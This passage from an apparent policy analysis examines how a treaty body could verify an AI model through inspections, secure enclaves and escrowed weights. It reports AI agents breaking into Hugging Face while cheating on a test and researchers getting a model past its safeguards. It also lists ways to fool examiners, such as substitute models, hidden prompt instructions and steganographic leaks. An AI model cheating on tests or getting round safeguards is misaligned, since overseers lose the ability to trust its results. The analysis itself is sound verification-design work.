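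The last step is to decide what information may leave the building. A verdict for each category of test would reveal little about the weights, but State B might want to see some of the evidence. The host needs to be able to remove real secrets, but not to suppress unfavourable findings. One possible template is the contract that Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models, signed with OpenAI in November 2026. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions.

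### Managed access

The building will also contain secrets that have nothing to do with the allegation. Managed access is the arms-control practice of letting inspectors in while shielding such secrets. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, a host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit the analysis of a sample to whether it contains a listed chemical. If the host shields anything, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors about it in some other way.

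The missile inspections between the United States and Russia worked on a similar principle. *If you can't trust then verify* describes how, for two decades, American inspectors waited outside a Russian missile factory and X-rayed any container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors checked the output of a plant in Utah. The inspectors had no reason to look inside smaller containers, whatever other secrets they held.

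State A could also shield the developer's other models, its customers' conversations and the layout of its data centre without weakening the examination much. The weights are harder to separate, because the same file contains the virology knowledge and the product of the developer's most valuable research. Developers and their evaluators already argue about this. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites a person with knowledge of such dealings, who said that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

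Examiners could be allowed to run any analysis they like on the weights without being able to copy them. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto" white-box access, and they warn that some outputs that look harmless can reveal the weights. An examiner who receives enough products of weights and activations, for instance, may be able to reconstruct the weights, whereas a small sample of the weights themselves is unlikely to do much harm. They therefore suggest that developers should be able to object to a particular request and have someone rule on it. Under a treaty, State A could not make that ruling, because that would give it a veto. A small panel that both sides accepted before the visit could rule instead, with a deadline of hours.

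Casper and colleagues expect a secure room at the developer's site to give auditors more flexible access than a remote connection, with less risk of a leak. The International Atomic Energy Agency has long worked in roughly this way, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries visiting nuclear sites. Casper and colleagues add that auditors may pose less risk than staff, since AI companies regularly try to hire each other's researchers. Their argument concerns commercial secrets, though, and a confidentiality agreement would do little to reassure State A about an examiner whose home government wants the weights.

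### What outside examiners have had so far

The AI Security Institute, Britain's national testing body, has worked with developers for three years and is not seeking to impose requirements on them, according to its paper *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). The institute also says that progress has outpaced several practices for overseeing the most capable systems, especially as risks now appear earlier, during a model's development. An examination just before release would come too late for those risks.

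In the United States, the Commerce Department's testing agreement with Anthropic did not prevent a dispute about what one of the company's models could do. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recounts that President Trump ordered agencies on 2 June 2026 to draw up a voluntary scheme for sharing advanced models with the government before release. Ten days later, the department used export controls to cut off all foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, after reports that Amazon researchers had got it to perform cybersecurity tasks its safeguards should have blocked. Anthropic said other available models could do the same. The company couldn't verify users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone, then restored it on 1 July after a private settlement.

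The public never saw the criteria for the shutdown. That might be tolerable when a government deals with a company under its own law, but State B would not accept such a settlement about State A's model.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from another non-profit then investigated at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had two days on site at first and six in the end. They had so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment and reliability they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, said afterwards that there were no good methods yet for understanding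 what many AI agents are doing when they work together.

If all three worked eight-hour days throughout, they spent 144 person-hours on site. The examiners in Taylor and colleagues' experiment had 240 hours to examine five fairly small models and still misjudged most of them.

Evaluators are similarly modest about ordinary testing. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of control over AI, said it was "very difficult" to ensure that results are informative beyond the test settings. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) of Scher and Thiergart's work repeats their doubts about the science of evaluation, but adds that evaluators might catch up if an international agreement slowed AI progress. If that is right, a treaty body's findings could become more reliable over time.

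The developers promised much deeper access in September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's and could observe training and talk to staff. Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this, and the two companies already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators opposed such arrangements in an open letter, arguing that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses.

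When the parties negotiated terms, Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, Reuters reported in October. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before would control their own conclusions and publications, but it kept the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said that it removed only confidential information and that evaluators could disclose major removals.

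In the same month, OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), and one said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed their account.

OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They receive some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including checkpoints, source code and training data. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms for one of them, a research group that will spend six weeks on site, and thezvi quotes much of the rest.

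| Assessor | What it examines | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI may withhold information and chooses which staff they can interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets its priorities within that run; narrower than the survey it had proposed |
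| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results about models in internal use only |
| Goodfire | The insides of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI granted this access voluntarily, and it goes well beyond black-box access, but it is much less than an employee has. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), HeadTopics' repost of an NPR report, includes an objection from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to meet other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

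Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Under a treaty, the same rule would let a developer suspected of a violation stop inspectors from publishing what its employees told them, unless the inspectors could establish it independently.

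As thezvi notes, none of the four assessors has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. That job is the closest to what a treaty body would do. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that limits on how developers build and release frontier models can take a form that outsiders can verify and audit. The November pilots will provide little evidence for or against this claim.

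### How a visit can fail

The simplest trick is to show the examiners a weaker model. State A's developer could delete the virology knowledge from a copy, as far as that is possible, and present the copy as the original. MIRI expects basic techniques for catching a substitute to be available soon, though the doubts about chip security apply to them too. A hash registered before the dispute and a comparison with the public service would make the trick difficult. Neither would help if the developer registered and released the weak model from the start and kept a stronger one. The examiners might notice if the data centre used more computing power than the declared model needs, or an employee might tell them about the stronger model.

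A host can also present the right model but interfere with the examination. It owns the machines, so it could add a hidden instruction to every prompt, tamper with the replies or quietly weaken the fine-tuning so that the refusals survive. To check for tampering with prompts or replies, the examiners could run a model with public weights on the same machine and compare its answers with those they got at home. To check the fine-tuning, they could first teach State A's model something harmless that it can't already know, such as a few hundred words of an invented language. If the model doesn't learn them, something is wrong with the setup. A careful host could interfere only during the real test, so the examiners should mix the checks in with it and not announce which is which.

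Running secret test questions on the host's machines exposes them almost as much as letting the developer run the test itself. Companies discussing embedded evaluation have also asked for their own employees to watch the evaluators work, according to Reuters, and in a treaty inspection those employees would see the questions. The usual remedy is to draw questions at random from a large bank for each visit. If the bank holds 10,000 questions and each visit uses 500, the host will have seen 5% of the bank after the first visit, and the second draw would include about 25 questions it has already seen.

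The examiners would have to write the most revealing questions on the spot, in response to the model's last answer, instead of taking them from a prepared bank. The host will probably see these questions. This may do less harm than it seems, since the questions suit one particular model, but the worked answers needed for fine-tuning are useful to anyone. If the examiners and the host wipe the machines together afterwards, that only partly solves the problem, because the host may have recorded everything.

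Judging by the Hugging Face investigation, a shortage of time and computing power is a more likely problem. If the examiners find nothing, a short visit favours the accused, although finding nothing in six days shouldn't clear anyone. The treaty's default terms could include a minimum number of examiner-days and chip-hours, and the right to extend a visit once if the results are unclear. The examiners could also report how much work they did, because State B can weigh a finding of "no help beyond the limit after 2,000 hours of expert work" but can't weigh "no violation" by itself.

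The last weakness is that the examiners leave without the model, so a later examiner can repeat the test (finding 7) only if the developer has kept the same weights. Requiring the developer to keep the examined version would help, unless the developer said it had lost the file. Before leaving, the examiners could copy the weights onto a drive and lock the drive in a sealed safe at the developer's site, with one key for each side. This would be sealing in place, so the treaty body would have custody of that copy even though the weights never left State A.

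## Remote examination in secure enclaves

An on-site visit protects State A's weights better than it protects the examiners' questions, because the questions run on machines the host owns. Remote examination is meant to keep both secret. The developer sends its encrypted weights and the examiners send their encrypted questions to a secure enclave, which runs an agreed test and releases an agreed type of result.

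Encryption alone isn't enough, because a computer can't ordinarily run a model without reading it. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* explains that the computation needs full access to the weights, inputs and outputs. Some machine therefore has to decrypt both files, and here the enclave does so.

### How a remote examination runs

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the procedure in a joint report by Google, several evaluators and OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the software. Adapted to the dispute over State A's model, it would run as follows:

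1. Both sides approve the code. The developer submits the program that runs the model, and the examiners submit the program that asks the questions and processes the answers. They can write these programs using a mock model and a mock test.
2. One party starts the enclave. Hosting it gives that party a single privilege, the power to switch it off.
3. The enclave proves what it is running by attestation. Besides the usual hashes and random number, the chip's signed certificate contains a public key that the enclave has just created.
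4. Each side checks the hashes, then sends its encrypted file and the key to it. It locks that key with the enclave's new public key, so no other machine can open it.
5. The enclave decrypts both files in protected memory, confirms that the weights match the hash the developer registered, and runs the test.
6. The result goes to the recipients the two sides chose beforehand. The enclave then shuts down and destroys its memory key.

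The hashes in step 3 are useful only if both sides know which software each one identifies. Trask and colleagues want engineers to build the software from public source code in a way that always produces an identical file. State B's engineers could then build it themselves and check that they get the same hash.

The developer's program may contain trade secrets, and the examiners' scoring program may reveal what they are looking for, so Trask and colleagues let each side hide parts of its code. Software then checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, such as basic arithmetic, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

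This prevents hidden code from leaking the questions, but the developer's code could still make the model perform worse during a test than it does for customers. Scher and Thiergart would also run the model in enclaves when it serves customers, so that an inspector could compare the hashes of the weights and code with those from the test. In 2024 they expected this to take one to four years to develop. They also suggest a secure record of every change to a model, because developers often alter models between outside testing and release. The record could show that the released version differs only slightly from the tested one.

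### What each side learns

| Party | What it learns | What the enclave should hide from it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The visible test code, how long the test ran, and any result the parties agree to share | The questions and the model's replies |
| Examiners | The result, and the replies if the agreement allows | The weights |
| Owner of the hardware | The size of the encrypted files and how long the test ran | The weights, the questions and the replies |

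The examiners get good evidence on finding 1 (whether this is the right model) and finding 2 (how it behaves on agreed tests). State A never sees the questions, so the examiners can reuse them next year, but State A also can't object to them or argue that an expert misjudged the model's reply. A treaty could have the enclave write an encrypted transcript, which an appeal panel could open if State A contested the verdict.

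The party hosting the enclave could also switch it off before the test finishes. The host wouldn't know how the test was going, but if State A had broken the treaty, it might expect the test to expose the violation. The treaty would need to give the examiners a right to restart the test, and to treat repeated shutdowns as a refusal to cooperate.

### Three places for the hardware

If the hardware is at the developer's site, the weights never leave State A, and most of the risk falls on State B. State A would have the physical access that attacks on enclaves often need, and with a stolen attestation key it could fake an enclave and read the questions.

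A neutral data centre would spread the risk more evenly. Scher and Thiergart describe a "mutually trusted data center" as one that both parties think is very unlikely to leak sensitive data. An ordinary commercial cloud probably wouldn't qualify, since its operator answers to some government. The two states would have to agree on which country hosts the centre, who builds it and who guards it. Baker and colleagues list small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure among the things that still have to be built. Scher and Thiergart add that a trusted data centre doesn't guarantee that the developer has brought the right model.

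The treaty body could also host the hardware, with the developer's encrypted weights, at its own site. Companies already plan for a similar division of roles when a customer wants to run another company's secret model. In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the model's owner decides which software may receive the key, and somebody else operates the machines. According to NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, the weights stay encrypted outside the enclave, so the operator's system never has a readable copy. Changing a driver or the program that runs the model changes the measurements, and someone has to approve the new measurements before the keys are available again.

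NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle* includes the operator's configuration in what the parties have to trust. State A would therefore want to inspect the treaty body's software as well as its building. Most of the risk would now fall on State A, because a spy on the treaty body's staff could get physical access to a machine while it was running the decrypted model.

Whether this arrangement counts as custody depends on who can release the key. If only the developer can, the treaty body can move or delete the encrypted file but can't run the model or let anyone else run it, so calling this custody would be misleading. If the developer and the treaty body must both agree, the treaty body can block use of that copy but can't authorise it alone. If the treaty body can release the key by itself to an approved program, it decides who uses the weights and therefore has custody, even though none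 of its staff can read them.

This matters if State B later asks for a second examination (finding 7). A developer with the only key could refuse to release it or say it was lost, and the treaty body would have a terabyte of data that it couldn't use. Dividing the key among several holders could prevent this, but it would give the developer less control.

### Rules for releasing a key

*Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, published by the Agentic AI Foundation in September 2026, describes the Weight Custody Manifest, an open specification that shows what the rules might look like. It has not yet reached version 1.0 and is meant for businesses that want to run a supplier's secret model on their own machines.

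The manifest is a file that identifies a set of weights and lists the software allowed to run them. The model's builder and its custodian both sign it. When a machine requests the key, the custodian's key-release service sends a single-use challenge and checks the machine's signed evidence against the manifest. It also checks that nobody has revoked the approval, then encrypts the key so that only that machine can decrypt it. If the machine doesn't renew its permission at set intervals, it must stop running the model and wipe the key.

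In a treaty, State A's developer would be the builder and the treaty body could be the custodian. They might sign a manifest that allowed one test program to run for a week, after which the permission would lapse automatically. State A should avoid putting the copies that serve its customers under the same rules, because the treaty body could then shut down the product by refusing a renewal. Baker and colleagues suggest that if a verification tool can also enforce the rules, several parties should have to approve any enforcement action.

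The format has had little testing. In the Agentic AI Foundation's demonstration, the key service released a placeholder key to approved software and refused it to altered software, but the evidence was synthetic and the demonstration used neither real weights nor a hardware enclave. The foundation also warns that an approved function for exporting data will still be in the program after the hashes match. State A's engineers would have to find such a function when they reviewed the code.

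### What the trials tested

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 pilot that OpenMined ran with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). The pilot used GPT-2, an open model from 2019, in place of Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of the institute's confidential data.

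The session took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds. The participants spent the rest of the time preparing and approving the computation. The researcher could see the model's full architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that ran Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, in Amazon enclaves. The enclaves supported only ordinary processors, not AI chips, so the researchers had to compress the weights to four bits each. They ran 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic replies.

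The enclave produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the less compressed model on an AI chip without an enclave. At those speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours instead of eight minutes and cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. Schnabl and colleagues report 21.7 times, but that figure matches their price for an ordinary processor without an enclave.

Most of the slowdown came from the lack of an AI chip. Without an enclave, the model ran at 2.04 tokens a second on the same number of processor cores, so the enclave itself reduced the speed by only about a tenth. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version on suitable AI chips to have perhaps a fivefold overhead.

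The two pilots of 2026 were the first to protect real secrets on both sides. In one, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an American non-profit, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model whose weights are secret. AVERI's prompts, which had never been shown to any model, came from the reserve set of the AILuminate safety benchmark and covered biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and several other hazards. In the other, Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same model with its own private prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that neither tester could see the weights and that Google could see neither the prompts nor the replies.

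The Singapore pilot is the closest so far to a treaty examination, because a government institute tested a foreign company's secret model without taking the weights or revealing its questions. But the company, Google, was willing and had not been accused of anything, and the two countries are on good terms. The published results also don't include a safety score. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI alone decrypted and graded the replies in its test, then gave Google a confidential report. AVERI was not paid.

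| Trial | Model | Test material | Hardware | Reported time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined pilot, 2024 | GPT-2 | Five rows of CAMEL-bio | Nvidia H100 | 71 seconds of computing and file transfer in a session of 28 minutes |
| Schnabl and colleagues, 2025 | Llama-3.1-8B, compressed | 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks | Ordinary processors | 1.84 tokens a second; $5.80 per 100,000 tokens |
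| Google pilots, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, size unpublished | Private prompts from AILuminate and from Singapore | Nvidia H100 | Overhead below 5%, from Nvidia's measurements |

If Nvidia's figure holds for larger systems, remote examination takes much less computation than a mathematical proof of the same test. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements, code review and coordination between the parties took the most effort. They hope to automate much of this work, but a treaty body would have to persuade two hostile governments to approve the same code, and the governments' legal review may well take longer than Google's did.

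Public bodies are interested in the method. The US standards agency NIST is collaborating with OpenMined to run evaluations that protect both developers and data owners. Three Google DeepMind researchers, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the approach is particularly important for sensitive tests, such as cybersecurity tests or those run by government bodies.

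### Research that is hard to approve in advance

All of these trials used prepared tests. For serious elicitation (finding 3), the examiners would have to change their approach as they went, and each new program would need approval from both sides. At the pace of the 2024 pilot, the two sides could approve about 17 programs in an eight-hour day, if they did nothing else and never disagreed.

The parties could approve a broad program in advance, such as one that lets examiners enter any prompt. This would work well for queries, because the prompts are data and the code stays the same. Examining the model's internals is harder, because examiners may need to write new analysis code every hour, and State A would have to check that none of it could reveal the weights. Scher and Thiergart expect enclaves to be usable for this kind of work, but only with "substantial complexity" in specifying the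 approved code and what the examiners may see.

They also mention a more speculative solution, in which the parties would jointly build an AI examiner. It could fine-tune the model, inspect its internals and choose its next experiment inside the enclave, then report only a conclusion. The parties would have to approve the examiner once instead of approving each experiment. But each state would worry that the other had trained it to miss something. The examiner would also have to be a better investigator than the AI agents used in the Hugging Face inquiry.

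### Results that give something away

Any output from the enclave could carry secrets, but the weights are fairly safe if the parties limit its size. If the examiners receive 1,000 replies of 4,000 characters each in a session, the output totals about four megabytes. Even if rogue code hid part of the weights in every byte, it would need 250,000 such sessions to extract State A's terabyte of weights.

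The test is much smaller than the weights. Five hundred questions of 200 characters each take up 100 kilobytes, so a detailed results file sent to the developer could contain all of them. The limit on what the developer receives should therefore be much tighter than the examiners' limit. For example, a pass or fail for each of ten categories takes only ten bits.

A state can also learn from a model without getting its weights, because developers can train another model on its replies. Apollo Research wants outsiders to test checkpoints during training, which would require large amounts of the model's written reasoning. MINT Research reports that Apollo sees this as a risk to the developer's intellectual property. Apollo would keep the work on machines the developer controls and limit how fast data can leave them.

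Another idea is to filter the text before it leaves. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system in which a language model from a different vendor monitors and paraphrases the text of the models it supervises. Paraphrasing would probably disrupt a message hidden in the choice of words. But in a biological-weapons test, it could also change a temperature or a quantity, and the expert would no longer be judging what State A's model wrote. It might be safer for the expert to read the original on a screen in a guarded room and take away only a grade.

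### Fine-tuned copies and larger models

Fine-tuning in an enclave has an advantage over fine-tuning on site, because the examiners can use worked answers to forbidden questions without showing those answers to State A's developer.

Fine-tuning a model during an examination produces a second model whose hash nobody has registered. This model may be more dangerous than the original because it no longer refuses requests. It also contains both sides' secrets, because the developer's research is in the weights and the examiners' worked answers have altered them. Neither side should be able to take it out of the enclave.

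The approved program could destroy the fine-tuned model after the test. A later examiner would then have to repeat the training from the same weights, examples and random numbers. Or the parties could keep an encrypted copy that neither could open alone, which would make the test easier to repeat but leave another dangerous model in storage.

Schnabl and colleagues propose tracking such versions with an enclave that compresses the original weights and signs a statement linking the hashes of the original and compressed weights. They suggest that the same step could cover fine-tuning. If the treaty body trusts the enclave, the procedure would also solve much of the problem of registered hashes no longer matching after ordinary rounding.

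The model's size is a harder problem. The 2026 pilots used one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. State A's model would need at least 13 such chips just to hold its weights. Fine-tuning all the weights would take about 16 terabytes of memory, or around 200 chips. The examination would also require proof of what every chip was running and encryption of the data passing between chips.

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart noted that Nvidia's H100 enclaves worked only with a single chip. Trask and colleagues name encrypted clusters of many machines as their next step. The earlier OpenMined pilot identified another difficulty with clusters, since the timing of messages between chips might reveal something about the model's design even if nobody could read the messages.

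A model compressed to fit on fewer chips isn't a good substitute for the original when testing what it can do. In Schnabl and colleagues' prototype, the compressed model scored 51.4% on the general knowledge test, while a less compressed version running on an AI chip scored 58.9%. They attribute the gap partly to the compression and partly to a difference in how much text the model could process at once. State B could reasonably say that a weakened model passing the test doesn't show that the original would pass.

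### Dependence on the chip maker

Trask and colleagues acknowledge that an enclave still requires trust. It protects the user as long as the company running the machines and the chipmaker don't collude against them. That may be a reasonable assumption for a business renting computers from a cloud provider, but it is much weaker in a treaty dispute, where one government might be able to give orders to both companies.

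The 2026 pilots also relied on the developer more than the full design would. Google owned the model, ran the cloud and operated the services that signed and checked the attestation report. It kept some of its code for running the model hidden, and outsiders couldn't reproduce every part of the enclave's software from source. AVERI knew about the hidden code and accepted the arrangement, but State B would have little reason to accept the same arrangement from State A.

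Even if all the software were open, the chip's lowest-level code would remain closed. Trask and colleagues point out that every user of the hardware gets the same code, so a cloud operator can't alter it to target one customer. This doesn't protect against the chip's maker, or against a government that persuades the maker to leave the same weakness in every chip.

If the chips come from State B, State A would have to put its weights on hardware that its rival may know how to open. If they come from State A, State B has to worry that State A could see its test questions or fake the results. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers, so that each party can rely on the attestation it trusts. That would make results harder to fake, but it would weaken secrecy, because a single broken enclave could leak the weights or the test. A maker in a third country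 would be preferable, if one made suitable chips and both states believed it was independent.

Scher and Thiergart considered secure evaluation "nearly solved in theory" for basic tests. They doubted existing chips partly because Nvidia didn't design its enclaves to resist advanced physical attacks, but more because AI chips hadn't faced enough real-world attacks for anyone to be confident in their security. If the existing hardware has flaws that nobody can repair, they thought it could take several years to provide even the basic guarantees that the examiners have the right model and that neither side's secrets leak.

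Until then, they suggest sending inspectors to a mutually trusted data centre with strong security, especially for fine-tuning or work on a model's internals. The inspectors could work much more freely there, but State A would depend on the guards and the searches at the door to keep its weights inside.

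## Central deposit with the treaty body

In a central deposit, State A's developer sends a copy of its weights to a facility that the treaty body runs. The developer keeps its own copy and continues to serve customers. Because the treaty body decides who may use the deposited copy, its examiners can retest the model without asking State A for another visit or key.

### The procedure

No treaty body has ever taken such a deposit, but it could use ordinary methods for handling secret files:

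1. The developer encrypts the weights at its own site and copies them to a drive. Couriers from both sides carry the drive to the store, and the key travels separately.
2. The treaty body decrypts the file on a machine with no network connection, computes its hash and compares it with the hash that the developer registered before the dispute. At one gigabyte a second, hashing State A's terabyte takes about 17 minutes.
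3. The treaty body encrypts the weights with a new key, stores them on drives that never connect to a network, and wipes the machine.
4. Several holders each receive a share of the new key, and nobody keeps the whole key.
5. For each test, enough holders meet to restore the key, and a test machine loads the weights into its memory.
6. The staff log who opened the deposit, when, which program they ran and what results left the building.
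7. When the case is over, the treaty body returns the drive or destroys the deposit.

Step 2 exposes the weights on the first day. The developer could instead register a hash of the encrypted file. The treaty body could check that hash without the key, but an encrypted file of meaningless data would also pass. State A could reasonably ask for step 2 to take place in an enclave.

The weights are also useless without the program that runs them, its settings and the table that converts text into tokens. The developer should deposit all of these, each with its own hash. If the dispute is about the service that customers use, the developer should also deposit the filters and standing instructions. If the program runs only on the developer's own chips, the store needs some of those chips, and spares if it will keep the model for years.

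The treaty body can confirm that the stored, encrypted file is intact by hashing it every month, which doesn't require the key. State A's inspectors can do the same.

Each log entry can also include the hash of the entry before it, so that nobody can change an old entry without changing every later one. Sending State A the latest hash each day would stop the treaty body from rewriting the log unnoticed. But the hashes wouldn't reveal an access that nobody logged, so State A would also want cameras and a count of the times anyone opened the safe.

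The last step is the least satisfactory. Returning the drive doesn't show that the treaty body kept no copy. Destroying the key is quicker than wiping every drive and makes the encrypted file permanently unreadable, but State A has to trust that nobody saved the key or the decrypted weights during a test. The treaty body would also have to destroy any fine-tuned versions its examiners made. If it destroys everything before an appeal, State A may lose evidence it needs.

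### Dividing the key

The usual way to divide a key is threshold sharing, in which any sufficiently large group of holders can restore the key and a smaller group learns nothing about it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. For a key that any three of five holders can restore, his method relies on the fact that three points determine a parabola.

Suppose the key is the number 7. The machine that divides it picks two more numbers at random, say 3 and 2, and forms the curve

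f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x²

The five holders receive the values at x = 1 to 5, which are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. The key is the value at x = 0. The first three holders can recover it from their shares:

3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7

Any other three holders can do the same with different multipliers. Two can't, because a parabola through their two points could cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use much larger numbers and keep only the remainders after division by a large prime, so two shares reveal nothing about the key.

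If a thief has a 10% chance of getting each share, and the five chances are independent, the chance of getting at least three shares is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

or about 0.9%. Requiring more shares would reduce this further, but holders can also lose their shares, fall out with the treaty body or receive orders from their government not to cooperate. The table assumes that each holder also has a 10% chance of being unavailable when the treaty body needs the key.

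| Shares needed, out of five | Chance that a thief can restore the key | Chance that the treaty body can't |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

The assumption of independence is optimistic. If there is also a 5% chance that a single flaw exposes all five shares, perhaps because every holder uses the same make of safe, the thief's chance with a threshold of three rises from 0.9% to about 5.8%. One government with influence over three holders would have much the same effect. The machine that creates and divides the key is another single point of failure, although the holders can generate their shares jointly so that no machine ever has the whole key.

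The parties also have to agree on who holds the shares. Suppose the holders are State A, State B, the treaty body and two neutral countries. With a threshold of three, State B and any two others could open the deposit, and State A couldn't stop them. State A might therefore demand that its share always be required. That is easy to arrange, but it would let State A refuse a second test.

Threshold sharing protects the weights only while they are in storage. To run the model, three holders have to combine their shares on a machine, which restores the key and decrypts the weights. Anyone who controls that machine can then copy both. Holders can decrypt a file jointly without restoring the key, but the readable weights still end up in the machine's memory. The protection therefore lapses during every test unless the key is restored inside an enclave, which has the weaknesses of current chips.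 Changing the key afterwards does not secure copies already made.

### What a draft treaty provides

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one of the fullest draft treaties on AI. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and aims to prevent anyone from building an AI much more capable than humans until researchers know how to make one safely. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate checks on compliance.

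The draft limits the computing used in training, measured in arithmetic operations. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can predict that reliably before training. The draft bans new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, somewhat below the 3 × 10²⁴ used for DeepSeek-V3. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs need no approval.

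These clauses affect the weights:

| Clause | What it provides |
|---|---|
| Article IV, 2(c) | Inspectors may not remove storage devices or data from the training facility |
| Article IV, 2(d) | A party gives the technical body checkpoints on request, including the final model |
| Article IV, 2(f) | The technical body shares information about declared runs with the United States and China |
| Article X, 4(b) | The technical body gives both countries all the information it receives or generates |
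| Article XIII, 2 | The technical body's officials test models at its own facilities or in monitored clusters of chips; parties get no access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees |

The first two clauses may look contradictory, since a checkpoint is data. They can be reconciled if the inspectors in Article IV represent the United States and China, and the checkpoints go to the technical body. On this interpretation, a national inspector can't take weights home, and the weights can leave the site only after a formal request.

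The draft permits central deposit but doesn't clearly require it. A party might "provide" a checkpoint by sending a copy or by making it available in a monitored data centre, and Article XIII allows tests in either place. Scher and colleagues leave the details of monitoring to an unwritten annex. The draft requires supervised access, logs and protection against copying for training data, but its clause on checkpoints includes none of these safeguards and sets no date for returning or deleting the files. Checkpoints are protected mainly by the technical body's general duty to keep "robust security practices".

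Testing at its own facilities would also require the technical body to own a lot of hardware. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 Nvidia H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so the 200 or so needed to fine-tune State A's model would cost roughly $6.3 million. That is more than two-fifths of the American testing centre's annual budget. The draft requires parties to declare and monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. If the same rule applied to the technical body, its test cluster would be about twelve times the threshold.

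The checkpoint clause covers only permitted training runs, which are below the draft's limit. It wouldn't cover a new frontier model, because the draft bans training one. It also wouldn't cover most of the leading models that existed before the agreement, as long as their developers didn't train them further.

However, further training could bring an old model under the clause. The draft treats any training of an existing model as "post-training", limits it to 10²³ operations, and includes it in the definition of a training run. On a literal reading, a developer that used between 10²² and 10²³ operations to update an old frontier model would have to report the run and hand over the resulting weights on request. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. If State A's model uses all of its trillion parameters for every token, the developer would reach 10²² operations after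 about 1.7 billion tokens. A large commercial update might well use that many, whereas fine-tuning to remove refusals would use far fewer.

The tests in Article XIII are meant to show whether the draft's limits on computing, chips and research need revision, which is not the purpose State B has in mind. The technical body can also pause a training run if it sees worrying capabilities. But State A's model is already trained, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that controlling the use of existing dangerous models would take more invasive measures than their draft contains. A treaty that limited biological-weapons capability would need a clause allowing the treaty body to request a finished model because of what it might be able to do.

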